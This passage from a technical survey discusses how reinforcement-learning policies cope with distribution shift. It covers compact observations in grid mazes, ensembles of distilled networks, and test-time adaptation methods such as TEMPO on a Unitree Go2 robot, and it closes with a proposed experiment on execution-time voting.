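Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *CROP: Towards Distributional-Shift Robust Reinforcement Learning Using Compact Reshaped Observation Processing*, tested this in small grid environments. Their method has the same abbreviation as the certification method CROP but is unrelated to it. Compact Reshaped Observation Processing replaces the full map with one of three smaller observations:

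- **Radius:** the 5 × 5 cells around the agent.
- **Action:** only the four cells that the agent could enter next.
- **Object:** the distance and direction to the nearest cells of each type, such as walls, holes and the goal.

PPO policies were trained on a single grid with holes, and the holes were then moved. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step, and lost 50 for falling into a hole, which ended the episode. Policies that received the full map walked into a hole in the new layout. Policies that received any of the three reduced observations reached the goal by the shortest route, with returns above 38. The radius and object versions also needed about half as much training as the full map.

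A second experiment used 100 random mazes for training and one unseen maze for testing. With the full map, policies did well on the unseen maze for roughly the first 100,000 steps of training. By 200,000 steps, their return on that maze had fallen almost to −100, the lowest possible, although they were close to optimal on the training mazes. With the reduced observations, the return stayed near 40. Policies trained on randomly cropped, shifted or partly covered maps did about as well on the unseen maze, but much worse on the training mazes.

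The benefit shrank in a harder test, where policies trained on one larger maze had to solve 100 others. The radius and action versions reached the goal in some of them, but all returns were far lower than in training. Giving a policy fewer details about a single maze is not enough to teach it general navigation.

The designer also has to know in advance what is irrelevant. The radius version could not observe the goal from its starting position in any of these experiments, so it had to learn where goals usually are. Moving the goal to an unusual place might therefore cause more trouble than moving a hole. The problem is harder for a camera-guided robot, because its program would have to find the relevant objects before hiding the rest.

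### Averaging different networks

Training several networks and averaging their outputs also reduces dependence on any single network. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train new networks to copy the actions of an already trained policy, a process called distillation. The copies start from different random weights. They agree closely in familiar states but can make different errors in unfamiliar ones, and averaging cancels some of those errors.

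In one test, a simulated arm was trained to reach a target from four shoulder positions spaced evenly in a circle around it, then tested with the shoulder anywhere on that circle. A single copy earned an average return of 0.78, ten copies 0.86 and a hundred copies 0.98, compared with 1.17 in the training positions.

More varied training helped at least as much. A single network that trained on eight shoulder positions instead of four earned 1.11, more than a hundred networks that trained on four. The paper's mathematical bound suggests why. Under strict assumptions, the loss in unseen environments is at most proportional to

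$$\kappa C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of networks, κ measures how far the unseen cases are from the training cases, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Adding networks reduces only the second term. Covering more cases in training reduces the first.

The method also helped in a grid of four connected rooms, with 200 layouts for training and 200 others for testing. The original PPO policy had a return of 0.74 on the test layouts. Ten copies of it did significantly better when they learned from a varied set of states in the training layouts. Collecting those states took about 12% more practice than training the original policy.

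Separately trained copies of a network can give different outputs even for the same observation, whereas execution-time augmentation combines outputs from a single network. The copies require extra training and one pass through every network at each step.

### Adjusting the policy after deployment

All these methods leave the policy's weights fixed once it is running. A policy can instead keep learning in its new environment, where it usually receives no reward. PAD (policy adaptation during deployment), which Hansen, Jangir and colleagues published in 2021, was an early method of this kind for policies that use camera images. With PAD, the policy learns from its own observations instead of rewards. Fang and colleagues still include PAD in their comparison.

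Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, adapt the policies of walking robots at test time, when the robot's weight or terrain has changed. They use the critic from training in place of the missing reward. In their simplest version, QMAX, the robot stores recent observations and regularly adjusts its policy to choose actions that the critic rates more highly, while the critic stays fixed.

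The danger is that the critic can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never experienced. The full method, TEMPO, therefore maximises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[Q(o_i,\pi(o_i)) + \lambda\, H\big(Z(o_i,\pi(o_i))\big)\Big]$$

where B is the number of stored observations in an update, o_i is one of them, and π(o_i) is the policy's action. This critic predicts a probability distribution Z over possible returns, and Q is its average. The entropy H is larger when the distribution is more spread out, so the second term discourages the policy from seeking actions about which the critic is overconfident. TEMPO also keeps and reuses observations with low predicted returns, since these are the situations in which the robot is struggling.

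The table shows the average returns of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, trained on flat ground with fixed physics. Its return in those conditions was about 25.6. The last column is the share of the lost return that TEMPO recovered.

| Change | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg on one lower leg | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 25% |
| 5 kg on one lower leg | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 24% |
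| 5 kg on the torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 49% |
| 7.5 kg on the torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 38% |
| Rocky ground, 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 34% |
| Rocky ground, 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 24% |

TEMPO recovered some of the lost performance in every case, but never more than half. It also helped when changes were combined. With 5 kg on the torso and the rockier of two terrains, it raised the return from 7.8 to 14.6. When the weight was removed and the ground was flat again, the adapted policy performed as well as the original, so adapting had not made it worse at normal walking.

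The gain was smaller on a real Go2 with weights on two of its lower legs. After four minutes of adaptation on its onboard computer, the robot's average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. Each trial lasted only three seconds, with five trials for each of five commands.

A fairer test starts from a policy already trained with varied physics (domain randomisation). Alfarra and colleagues report that TEMPO still improved such a policy on rocky ground, but they show the gain only as curves and don't state its size. They also added TEMPO to Rapid Motor Adaptation, a policy design that estimates changes in the robot's physics as it walks. That policy had trained with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and up to 1 kg of extra torso weight. In tests with friction as low as 0.1 and loads of 5 to 10 kg, it performed better with TEMPO than with its built-in adaptation alone.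 Adaptation therefore seems to help even after varied training, though the figures in the table probably overstate how much it would help a well-prepared robot.

TEMPO is also limited by how slowly it adapts. The real robot makes 50 observations per second, so with the settings from the simulation, TEMPO would need about 40 seconds to collect enough observations for its first update and would then update roughly every 2.6 seconds. It can adjust to a heavy load that the robot carries for several minutes, but not to a patch of ice that makes the robot fall within a second.

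TEMPO also needs a critic that can run on the real robot, which rules out critics that require the simulator's true state, such as the fall-recovery drone's.

### What a test of voting would need

The lander, LIBERO and Atari experiments tested execution-time voting on familiar tasks, so they don't show whether it would help in new environments. One direct test would be to train policies on 200 Procgen levels, then run each policy with and without voting on both those levels and new ones. If voting helped equally on both, it would be correcting general mistakes. A larger gain on the new levels would be evidence that it helps with unfamiliar scenes.

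The test would also need a version that acts on a single noisy copy, to separate the effect of the vote from that of the noise. The experimenters should choose the amount of noise and the number of copies on a third set of levels, because choosing them on the test levels would inflate the result. About 1,250 episodes per version would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the success rate rose from 70% to 75%. The test would also need several training runs, since a vote may compensate for the flaws of one network but not another.

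Changed dynamics require a separate test, such as lowering the lander's gravity from −10 to −5. Voting helps less there, because the copies of the present observation add no information about gravity. It could still help indirectly if weaker gravity took the lander into states where the policy has small pockets of wrong actions. Comparing voting with a policy that has memory would show whether computing time is better used on several copies of the present observation or on a record of past ones.
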